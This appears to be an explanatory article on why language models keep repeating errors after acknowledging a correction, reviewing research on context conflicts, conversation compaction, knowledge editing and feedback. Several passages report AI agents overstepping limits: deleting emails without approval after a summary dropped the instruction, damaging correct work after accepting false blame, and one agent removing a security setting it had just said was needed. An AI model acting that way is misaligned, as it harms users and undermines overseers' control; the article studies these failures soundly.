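Each block of extra text stayed in the prompt for only one turn, and at record 100 the typical prompt grew only from about 5,860 tokens to 6,670. This small amount of irrelevant text was enough to disrupt a value that the model had to carry from reply to reply, while tasks that needed only the current record remained mostly correct. If a user digresses about tolls and then asks when the bridge opened, the model also has to recover information from earlier in the conversation. The comparison is loose, though, because the model doesn't have to rewrite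 the opening year at every turn.

Serval then tested what happened to a wrong value already in the conversation. At about record 100, with no irrelevant text, the experimenter added ten to the count in the model's own reply. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message began with the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two turns.

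A single reminder was much less reliable. In another experiment with the irrelevant blocks, Serval gave the correct count once, right after the first mistake. Of the 15 runs that needed the reminder, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered for a while before failing again, one recovered only briefly, five never recovered, and one had too few records left to judge.

This is a useful parallel to a correction that works for one reply and then fails. But the model was small, had reasoning switched off, and was following instructions to continue a count. Adding one to the previous number is a sensible way to do that, even if that number is wrong. A model has no comparable reason to keep using a date it has already acknowledged as false.

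### Shortened conversations

Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, while truncation deletes it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe compaction as starting once the conversation fills a set fraction of the context window. They tested it at about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 80% of a 128,000-token window.

If the conversation grows long enough to need another compaction, the model that writes the summary works from the previous summary and the newer messages, according to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026). It therefore can't go back to the original transcript to recover a correction that the previous summary omitted.

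Suppose that the bridge conversation continued for hours and the software compacted it. Any of these sentences could appear in the summary:

- "The county register gives the bridge's opening year as 1935."
- "The assistant gave 1932, and the user supplied a register entry."
- "The user is researching a bridge that opened in 1932."

The first would help because it keeps the correct date and removes the competing one. The second leaves out both the correct year and the fact that the assistant withdrew 1932. The third states the mistake as fact, with nothing in the text to indicate that it is wrong.

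Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest how a summary can lose a correction. The researchers note, citing Anthropic, that summarisers focus on the task's goal, current state and next steps. They added instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" to long conversations and checked whether the summaries kept them. On average, the summaries kept only 17%. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another.

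In one test, an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before deleting them. It deleted none before compaction, the step that summarizes the earlier conversation. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13.

Like these instructions, a withdrawal tells the model how to treat other information. A summary focused on the next step might easily keep the topic of the bridge but omit the exchange about its date. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries also tend to lose exact numbers and exceptions first. Neither paper tests whether a summary records that the assistant has withdrawn an answer.

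Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a coding task in which a summary turned a limited fix into an instruction to remove calls to a function everywhere. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found cases where a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, which led the agent to stop too early.

Chen and colleagues tested 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. Partway through each task, a model summarised the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from that summary. The agent's success rate averaged 56.7% across twelve summarising models and was highest with Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%. Some of the loss may come from ordinary variation between attempts, or from the limit on further actions, which allowed no more than the original successful run had used.

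Compaction doesn't always reduce success so sharply. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models with million-token windows performed about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens, 380,000 or in between. Yet in one set of programming tasks, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating. A model can complete a task after losing instructions the user still expected it to follow, so a good success rate doesn't show that corrections survived.

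A correction can also fail when the evidence behind the original answer has been lost. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each. The conversation contains the false claim that the pens cost $27 in total, so the model arrives at $55 instead of $46. If a compressed note keeps only the $55, telling the model that the pen calculation was wrong doesn't help, because it no longer has the prices and quantities it needs to recalculate the total.

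With such a note, four of the eight models Kwon tested tended to repeat the wrong total, while the other four declined to answer. When the software required an answer in a fixed field, the models that had declined gave the wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases, but in none when the note was empty. In Kwon's tests the correction came after the compression, while in the bridge example it came before. But a summary that kept 1932 and dropped the register entry would leave the model in much the same position.

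Truncation avoids this problem because it doesn't rewrite anything. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found it competitive with summaries when the space limit was moderate, but its agents could look up earlier information again. Once truncation has removed both dates, a chatbot without access to the county register has to rely on its stored knowledge, which is where 1932 came from.

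## Why the error returns when the question is asked from another angle

The corrected year is in the context, but the weights may still favour 1932. The model combines the two again for every new question, so it can return to 1932 when the question is asked differently.

After a model reads a false statement, the wording of the next question can strongly affect whether it gives the answer it learned in training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by one of several wordings of the same question. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the capital it had learned in training when the prompt continued "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

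These models process text from left to right, so the false statement produced the same internal results whichever wording came after it. The difference must have arisen while the model was processing the question. In the bridge conversation, the model can therefore use 1935 for one answer and not for the next.

### Four probes of one correction

A user could check the bridge correction with any of these messages:

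1. "When did the bridge open?"
2. "What was the bridge's first year in service?"
3. "How old was the bridge in 1950?"
4. "Write captions for these ten photographs of local landmarks." (One of them shows the bridge.)

Repeating the original question is the easiest test for the model to pass. In both the register entry and the acknowledgement, 1935 appears near words such as "bridge" and "opened", so the model can copy the year from either. It only has to give those passages more weight than its first answer, where 1932 appears near the same words.

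The paraphrase shares fewer words with the correction, so the model has to treat "first year in service" and the opening year as the same fact. If it doesn't, its answer depends less on the register entry and more on its weights.

To give the bridge's age, the model first needs the opening year. A model that writes out its working can start with "the bridge opened in 1935", which brings it back to the original question, and then subtract. A model that answers immediately has to find the right year and subtract it before it writes anything.

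The caption request doesn't mention a date. The model may have already written something like "The bridge, which opened in" before it has to produce a year, and the surrounding text is about photographs and other landmarks. The caption will be right only if the correction influences a single word in a task about something else.

One result from Fouilhé and colleagues suggests that captions are riskier than questions. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence, "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B gave the learned capital in 71% of tests. The researchers used raw text without chat formatting and left the models no room to reason, so this figure isn't an estimate for chatbots. National capitals, unlike an obscure county bridge, are also among the facts that models recall best.

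### What makes a model follow the context

The task makes a large difference. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicting facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. They looked for questions that each model answered consistently across several wordings, and treated those answers as its stored knowledge. They then prepared passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might be that the gravity of Mars made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did.

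Contradictions between the passage and the models' stored knowledge made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but all six did worse when they had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its stored knowledge.

The passage also interfered when the models were told to rely only on their own knowledge. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. So even an explicit instruction doesn't fully separate the passage from the model's own knowledge. A request for captions contains no such instruction and resembles tasks that models often complete from general knowledge.

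In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each question came with a sentence naming a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw only that sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn. A smaller test with 100 questions added instructions about which source to use.

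The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. Wikipedia page views determined which subjects counted as obscure or well known.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects | With instructions to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
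| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 nearly always accepted the false sentence when it came alone. They accepted it less often after answering the question themselves, mainly when the subject was well known. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time.

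The comparison between one turn and two is imperfect because the two-turn prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed. That wording might have made the models more cautious, whether or not they had answered before.

A county bridge is an obscure subject, so these results suggest that a current model would usually accept the register entry. Wrong answers also don't seem especially hard to change. In a version that quoted the model's earlier answer within a single turn, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference. But Jeripity Venkata measured only the reply immediately after the false sentence. A model that accepts a correction in that reply could still go back to its old answer when it writes a caption several messages later.

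Repeating a correction can make it more effective. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every model in the older Pythia family favoured it in 85% to 97% of tests. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage helped models answer from it about as much as explaining the contradiction did, and sometimes more.

The remaining mistakes in that experiment tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often in the context. A transcript that mentions 1932 five times and 1935 once could therefore push the model back towards 1932. In that case, the repeated mentions and the model's stored knowledge would both favour the wrong year.

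When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the claim, all 31 models followed the context more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

Unrelated text had no consistent effect. When a paragraph about plant cells came between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In one of the Ministral 3 models, the paragraph lowered the rate by 38.8 percentage points. A digression about tolls might therefore strengthen the bridge correction in one model and weaken it in another.

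### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two well-known studies of this conflict had produced very different results. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues later reported that models followed such a passage about 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to differences between the passages. Longpre's team replaced a name in an existing text, which left other details that still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout. Jeripity Venkata didn't test this explanation directly, but the increase that Fouilhé and colleagues saw with fluent passages supports it.

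In *Task Matters*, models that had to answer from the passage alone showed no strong preference for plausible passages over absurd ones. This seems to contradict the previous point, but a passage can be absurd and still coherent, like a detailed story about a dance party on Phobos. Models may respond more to whether a passage's details fit together than to whether its claim is likely.

The studies also differed in the tasks and the amount of evidence they used. Sun and colleagues point out that most earlier work used only questions that the model was supposed to answer from a passage, so it couldn't show how the outcome changes with the task. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study in which models saw 50 to 100 passages at once and fell back on memorised answers less than 4% of the time.

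Some conclusions came from testing a single wording. A 2023 study of capital cities by Qinan Yu and colleagues used one question format and found that models relied more on stored knowledge for countries that appear often in training text. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test, they found a clear effect in 17 of 31 models and none in Qwen3-32B. So the greater resistance that Jeripity Venkata found for well-known subjects may not extend to every model. A percentage from any one of these studies is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would use the register entry, unless the user's request closely resembles the test.

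### Facts that follow from the correction

Correcting one fact often changes the answers to other questions. Suppose the bridge is in the United States and the user asks who was president when it opened. The answer would be Herbert Hoover for the wrong date, 1932, and Franklin Roosevelt for the corrected date, 1935. If the model answered "Hoover", it would repeat the error without mentioning a date.

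Researchers first studied this problem in models whose weights they had edited. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark with six types of test. In its main example, an edit makes a man called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
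| Logical generalization | Facts that follow logically from the change | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | Facts that the model reaches through the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Questions that lead to the changed fact from another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now has Carminowe as a sibling |
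| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson now has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the same subject | Prince's mother is still the same |

The question about the president is an example of Compositionality I, because the model has to go from the bridge to its opening year and from that year to a president.

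The researchers kept an edit in the test only if the model gave the new fact when asked for it directly, so the failures they counted closely resemble the bridge case, in which a model states the corrected fact but doesn't apply it elsewhere. These failures were common. On one set of invented changes, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.7% after an editing method called ROME had altered its weights.

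The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With this method, LLaMA averaged 82.5% on the same set and GPT-3 averaged 90.3%. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes this advantage to the model's ability to connect facts through the context, without the side effects of changing its weights.

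Later work supports both parts of that explanation. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) teaches a model to give a fact as an answer, but doesn't store the fact in a form suited to starting another lookup. The model needs that second lookup to work out the profession of Prince's new sibling. On side effects, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact in the weights can turn correct answers about facts up to five links away into wrong ones.

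A user's correction is already in the context, so it should have the same advantage as the "Imagine that" prompts. But even with those prompts, GPT-3 passed only about a third of the logical generalization tests on the sets with recent facts and popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer. And the prompts contained no earlier wrong answer from the model.

#### Combining the correction with other facts

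Newer models can combine facts from the context very well, at least over short distances. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that require several facts. For example, asking for the birth year of the director of *Jaws* requires two.

When the prompt supplied both facts, with invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory, all three models answered every question correctly. When the models had to recall both facts from training, they answered only 37% to 64% of the questions correctly, although they could recall each fact separately. Longer chains were difficult even with every fact in the prompt, and the best model answered only 29% of six-fact questions correctly.

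So a current model shouldn't need to write out its reasoning to combine two simple facts from a conversation. The question about the president is harder because the correct year is in the context, while the list of presidents and the competing year are both in the weights.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied this kind of mixture in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to override the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

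In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes and effects. The models were right at least 90% of the time when a statement in the prompt agreed with their stored knowledge. When the statement contradicted that knowledge, they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5 ran in reasoning mode, so reasoning didn't solve the problem.

This probably overstates how hard it is to apply a real correction. In one example, the prompt states that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model could reasonably doubt the statement or the conclusion. A register entry about a bridge, however, is ordinary evidence, and the bridge's age can be found from it by subtraction.

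Yamin and colleagues also point out that a model can't always tell from the question that the new information matters. A question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention Paris, so the model has to recall where the tower is before the statement about Paris becomes relevant. Similarly, if a user asks for the age of "the county's longest bridge", the model has to work out which bridge that is before it can apply the correction.

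#### Updating a conclusion

Small models can fail to revise a conclusion even when all the relevant facts are in the prompt. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave models a short logic problem and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain, then changed the premises slightly and asked again. Only some of the changes affected the right answer.

Out of only 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 correctly before the change and 14 after it. When the change should have altered the answer to a problem it had first answered correctly, the model kept its old answer 60% of the time.

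Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy depended on the type of change. It got every problem right when the new premise directly supported the conclusion, and every problem wrong when the change removed the support for a conclusion or added a fact that defeated it. If this pattern holds more widely, a user who says only that 1932 is wrong gives the model a harder task than one who supplies 1935, because the model has to abandon a conclusion without receiving a replacement.

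These results are too few to show how common the problem is. On a separate set of 20 problems, the larger Qwen3-4B fell from 0.650 to 0.450, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell only from 0.950 to 0.850. Dhanda also compared the probabilities of the three possible labels directly, so the models could not write out their reasoning. The experiment is still useful because it separates two problems. A model may use the corrected fact when asked for it and still keep a conclusion it drew from the old fact.

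### Errors that survive a fresh chat

If an error came only from the transcript, starting a new chat would remove it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and 200 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. After each answer, Tran asked the model to answer again, changing its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. The model was wrong both times on 81 questions.

Asking the original question in a fresh chat corrected none of these errors. Repeating the request in the same chat, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them. When Tran allowed the model to abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions and got the rest wrong. Giving the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

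Tran set the models to choose the most likely token every time, so the same question in a new chat was almost certain to produce the same answer. Even so, the wrong answers in the new chat must have come from the weights rather than the transcript, because that chat contained no earlier mistake to copy.

Tests on four more groups of 61 to 230 errors each gave similar results. The groups covered four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and starting a fresh chat fixed at most 5% of the errors.

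Unlike the error in the bridge example, none of the 81 errors had been acknowledged by the model before Tran tried to repair them. But these errors show that the weights alone can keep producing the same wrong answer, so the register entry in the bridge conversation may have to override the model's tendency to answer 1932 each time the date matters.

In Tran's test of four models, adding a sentence from a reference document to the context repaired 67% to 76% of errors if the sentence contained the right answer, but only 2% to 12% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had been answering correctly.

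Qwen2.5-7B accepted a wrong answer almost as often as a right one. When Tran's second message simply stated the right answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers. When the message stated a plausible wrong answer instead, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 right ones. A model that changes its answer after a correction may therefore be repeating the user's answer without having compared it with the evidence.

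## Why admitting an error does not ensure that the answer changes

The model in the bridge example generates its acknowledgement token by token, like any other reply. A person who admits a mistake has usually changed their mind first, but a model can write an admission without any comparable change.

An ordinary chatbot also has no component that checks later replies against the acknowledgement, so if the model answers 18 a few questions later, nothing flags the conflict. Two separate probabilities matter here:

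p(acknowledges the error | conversation up to the correction)

p(uses 1935 | conversation up to the later question)

The probability that the model acknowledges the error can be close to 1 while the probability that it then answers 1935 is much lower. Writing the acknowledgement should raise the second probability somewhat, since it repeats 1935 in the context, but only experiments can show by how much.

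### What training may reward

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. An apology followed by the right date would probably score well. If the scorer sees only that reply, training rewards the apology and never penalises the model for repeating the wrong date, 1932, ten messages later. Testing this conjecture would require varying the reward for apologies during training and counting repeated errors.

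Some indirect evidence suggests that automatic scorers can fail to detect whether a mistake has been fixed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models rewrite faulty replies, once with a user's feedback and once without. They then took the cases where only the rewrite with feedback fixed the problem and asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrite was better.

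When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the replies, the judge chose the fixed one in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases from real conversations. With replies from the smaller Qwen3-8B, it chose the fixed one in 80.9% and 54% of cases, respectively. A larger share of the changes in rewrites made without feedback were stylistic, and the researchers conclude that the judge favoured style over substance. They also cite a 2025 study by Yuhan Liu and colleagues in which a reward model, which developers use to score replies during training, preferred replies written without the user's feedback.

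The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. A model judged which rewrites had fixed the problem, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The experiments make it more plausible that training could favour replies that look corrected, but they do not show that it does, because they involved no training and did not look at apologies.

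### Requests that the user clarifies

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, measured acknowledgement and revision separately. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem and must say why a rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

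Lin and colleagues, who work at Meta, call this *early posterior collapse*. Ideally, a model would keep several readings of an ambiguous request open and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(reading | conversation, clarification) ∝ p(clarification | reading, conversation) × p(reading | conversation)

Suppose the user's clarification is 99 times as likely if the memo is for a postmortem as if it is for the board. A model that had considered the two readings equally likely would now give the postmortem a probability of 99%. A model that had been 99% sure of the board meeting would only reach 50%, and one that had been completely certain would not change its estimate. These numbers are invented. The researchers inferred the collapse from replies that kept traces of the discarded reading, which they call *old-hypothesis contamination*, and did not observe such probabilities inside a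 model.

The main dataset contained 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request that a later message clarified. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose these older models because newer preview versions might change during the paper's review. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the replies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both succeeded on more tasks when the clarified information came first than when the ambiguous request did. Pro's success rate was 50.0% compared with 42.8%, and Flash's was 55.4% compared with 45.7%. Yet Pro followed the user's explicit constraints equally often in both orders, and Flash did so only slightly less often when the ambiguous request came first. This fits the idea that an early guess affects the reply in ways that a list of constraints doesn't capture. But the researchers acknowledge that the position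 of the text in the prompt could also explain part of the difference. Contamination also did not rise consistently in both models when the ambiguous request came first.

The next table compares how often the models acknowledged the clarification with how often they revised their work. Lin and colleagues report only the two overall rates, not how often a single reply did one without the other. If both rates cover the same replies, at least 7.1% of coding replies acknowledged the clarification without revising the work, because 13.6% didn't revise the work and only 6.5% didn't acknowledge the clarification.

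| Task | Acknowledged (%) | Revised (%) | Acknowledged but not revised (%, calculated limits) | Mean contamination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 93.5 | 86.4 | 7.1 to 13.6 | 0.213 |
| Planning | 96.4 | 93.3 | 3.1 to 6.7 | 0.164 |
| Writing | 84.0 | 94.3 | 0 to 5.7 | 0.149 |

Acknowledging a correction and acting on it do not always occur together. In coding tasks, models that acknowledged a clarification still failed to revise their work between 8% and 15% of the time. In writing tasks, at least 10.3% of replies made the revision without any acknowledgment. Across all tasks, Flash revised its work 92.7% of the time and acknowledged the clarification 89.5% of the time.

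"Revised" is also a lenient standard, because a reply can change in response to a clarification and still not do what the user wanted. In another part of the study, when the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded on 24.4% of coding tasks and 69.3% of writing tasks.

Errors may be especially hard to correct in code because other parts of a program come to depend on an early assumption. A model might accept a new requirement for a function but keep the inputs it chose for the old requirement, which other parts of the code rely on. Similarly, if the model in the bridge conversation had already written a timeline of the bridge's anniversaries, it could change the opening year at the top but leave the later entries counted from 1932.

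When a model summarised a conversation that was still ambiguous, 62.5% of the summaries presented the open question as settled, and 5.0% contained the wrong reading. Replacing the full history with a summary raised the models' success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but also raised the contamination score from 0.177 to 0.228.

In a small additional test, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. The researchers present this as a check on their explanation, not as a general remedy. The result suggests that the models had the information they needed to drop their old reading of the request but did not always do so without being told to.

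All these results depend on a Gemini model's assessment of replies from Gemini models, and the researchers call for human evaluation. The tasks also involve misread requests rather than factual errors. They are easier than the bridge example in that the weights contain no stored answer about what the user's memo is for, but harder in that restructuring a program takes more work than replacing one year with another. The percentages therefore can't be used as a repeat rate, especially since the study did not test the corrected point again later.

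### How much good feedback helps

A model might fail to revise an answer because the feedback was vague or wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Feedback Friction* by making the feedback nearly ideal. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, a second model, usually GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. Software masked the final answer in the feedback. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt.

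The researchers tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of problems. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. It stayed below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

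Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the task and version, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to use the feedback. Most of the rest involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

Some of the failures seem to be simple repetition. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model could find the right answer by its fourth attempt by ruling out each option the feedback had rejected, but models often kept choosing the same one or two options. When the researchers had two Llama models generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any the models had already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

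In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to say which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. After feedback to reconsider which crop came first, it chose wheat again for the same reason. But accounts of the Green Revolution often begin with Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key may be wrong, and a model that keeps its answer under criticism may be right.

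Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause and excluded several candidates:

- **Overconfidence:** the probability that a model gave its first answer did not predict whether it would eventually correct it.
- **Familiarity:** models were no more resistant on subjects with many Wikipedia page views, which served as an estimate of how often those subjects appeared in training.
- **Complexity:** the number of reasoning steps a problem required had little connection with resistance.
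- **Particular questions:** different models got stuck on different problems, so a few unusually difficult questions could not explain the pattern.

The researchers did not find the cause. Their category of "feedback resistance" may also include inability, since a model can follow an explanation of its mistake and still be unable to do the mathematics. Inability is much less likely in the bridge example, because the user has supplied the answer.

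Don-Yehiya and colleagues obtained more encouraging results when they asked for a single rewrite. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, user feedback raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. The automatic check was unreliable on these conversations, so the results for planted errors are stronger evidence. One planted error changed a command to delete inactive accounts from a database so that it deleted every account. Feedback that explained how to fix the planted errors raised the share resolved from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.

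More specific feedback helped more. In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B succeeded 49.2% of the time without feedback, 59.5% when told only that its reply was wrong, about 66% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when also given the solution. This supports the earlier suggestion that supplying 1935 works better than just objecting to 1932.

The two studies are compatible. Jiang and colleagues withheld the right answer and repeatedly retested a model on the problems it had failed, while its wrong attempts accumulated in the prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues often gave the solution and needed only one successful rewrite. Together, their results suggest that feedback usually helps, but that some errors remain even after a clear explanation, particularly in small models. Both studies stopped once the model had revised its answer, so neither shows how long a revision lasts.

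### Confessing to errors that did not happen

Models sometimes admit to errors they did not make, which makes an admission less informative. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models accept blame for correct work, using a benchmark of 365 tasks for AI agents. In each task, the work is already correct when a message, a file or some other part of the agent's surroundings presents that work as the cause of a later problem.

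In one task, a manager claims that the settings for a website's security certificate caused a fault. The agent can see records that support the existing settings, but it can't access the outside system with the information needed to settle the question. The agent should leave the settings alone and ask for evidence.

The researchers tested 14 recent models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least some of the blame in 3.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%. The rate was 41.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.7% for Qwen-3.5-9B, the highest of the group. Another model judged the runs, and it agreed with human experts in 85.0% of those the researchers audited.

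A *likelihood ratio* shows how much an admission should affect a user's view of the original answer:

p(admits an error | answer was wrong) ÷ p(admits an error | answer was right)

Suppose a model admits an error 90% of the time when a user challenges a wrong answer and 30% of the time when the user challenges a right one. An admission is then three times as likely if the answer was wrong, so a user who had thought the answer equally likely to be right or wrong should raise the probability that it was wrong from 50% to 75%.

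These numbers are invented, but the false-confession rates that Mao and colleagues measured show how much the result could vary. If every model admitted 90% of its real errors, Claude Sonnet 5's false-confession rate of 3.5% would give a ratio of about 26, and an admission would raise the probability of a real error from 50% to 96%. Qwen-3.5-9B's rate of 68.7% would give a ratio of only 1.3 and raise the probability to 57%. The benchmark deliberately uses accusations that an agent can't check, so false confessions may be less common when the model can examine the evidence.

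In the bridge conversation, the register already shows that 1932 is wrong, so the user needs to know whether the model will keep using 1935. The relevant ratio for predicting this is how often the model acknowledges an error before a correction that lasts, divided by how often it does so before one that fails. A model that apologises after almost every challenge will apologise in nearly all cases of both kinds, so the ratio will be close to 1 and the user can learn almost nothing from the apology about what the model will do next.

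Mao and colleagues also found that what an agent said about the accusation did not always match what it did. Kimi K3 and Hy3 each accepted the blame in 17.0% of runs, but Kimi K3 damaged the correct work in 23.4% of runs and Hy3 in 30.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, more than three times as often as it accepted the blame. Grok 4.5 accepted the blame but left the work intact in 6.4% of runs.

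In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that no replacement certificate was available and that removing the existing setting would disable the site's secure connection, but it removed the setting anyway. This differs from repeating an old date because the agent abandoned something correct, but in both cases the model writes down the relevant fact and then acts against it.

### Describing the evidence without changing the conclusion

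In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) used a simpler test. They generated logic problems about invented things and asked models what new evidence meant and whether their conclusions still held. In a simplified example, a model is told that Kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a Kitylu, so it concludes that Atool glows. It is then told that Atool is an exception.

In one type of problem, the models said after each new fact whether the conclusion followed, and then whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. When a new fact overturned a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but correctly changed its answer in only 20.3%. In at least three-quarters of these cases, therefore, it labelled the evidence correctly and still got the conclusion wrong. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar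 gap, with 85.1% of its labels and 14.9% of its conclusions correct.

The wording may explain part of the gap. In everyday English, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, but the rules of these problems require the model to withdraw the old conclusion. A general tendency to answer "yes" would also make models look better at keeping conclusions than at withdrawing them.

The models' accuracy in labelling the new facts also depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma 4 31B labelled only 26.4% of the overturning facts correctly, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. So a correct description of the evidence may depend on what the model has just written, rather than come from a stable understanding that the model fails to apply.

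Reasoning had very different effects in different models. Without it, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported its conclusion than when the fact overturned it. With reasoning, the difference almost disappeared. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a 67-point difference on the same type of problem and almost none on a second type, in which members of a category inherit its properties unless a rule blocks them.

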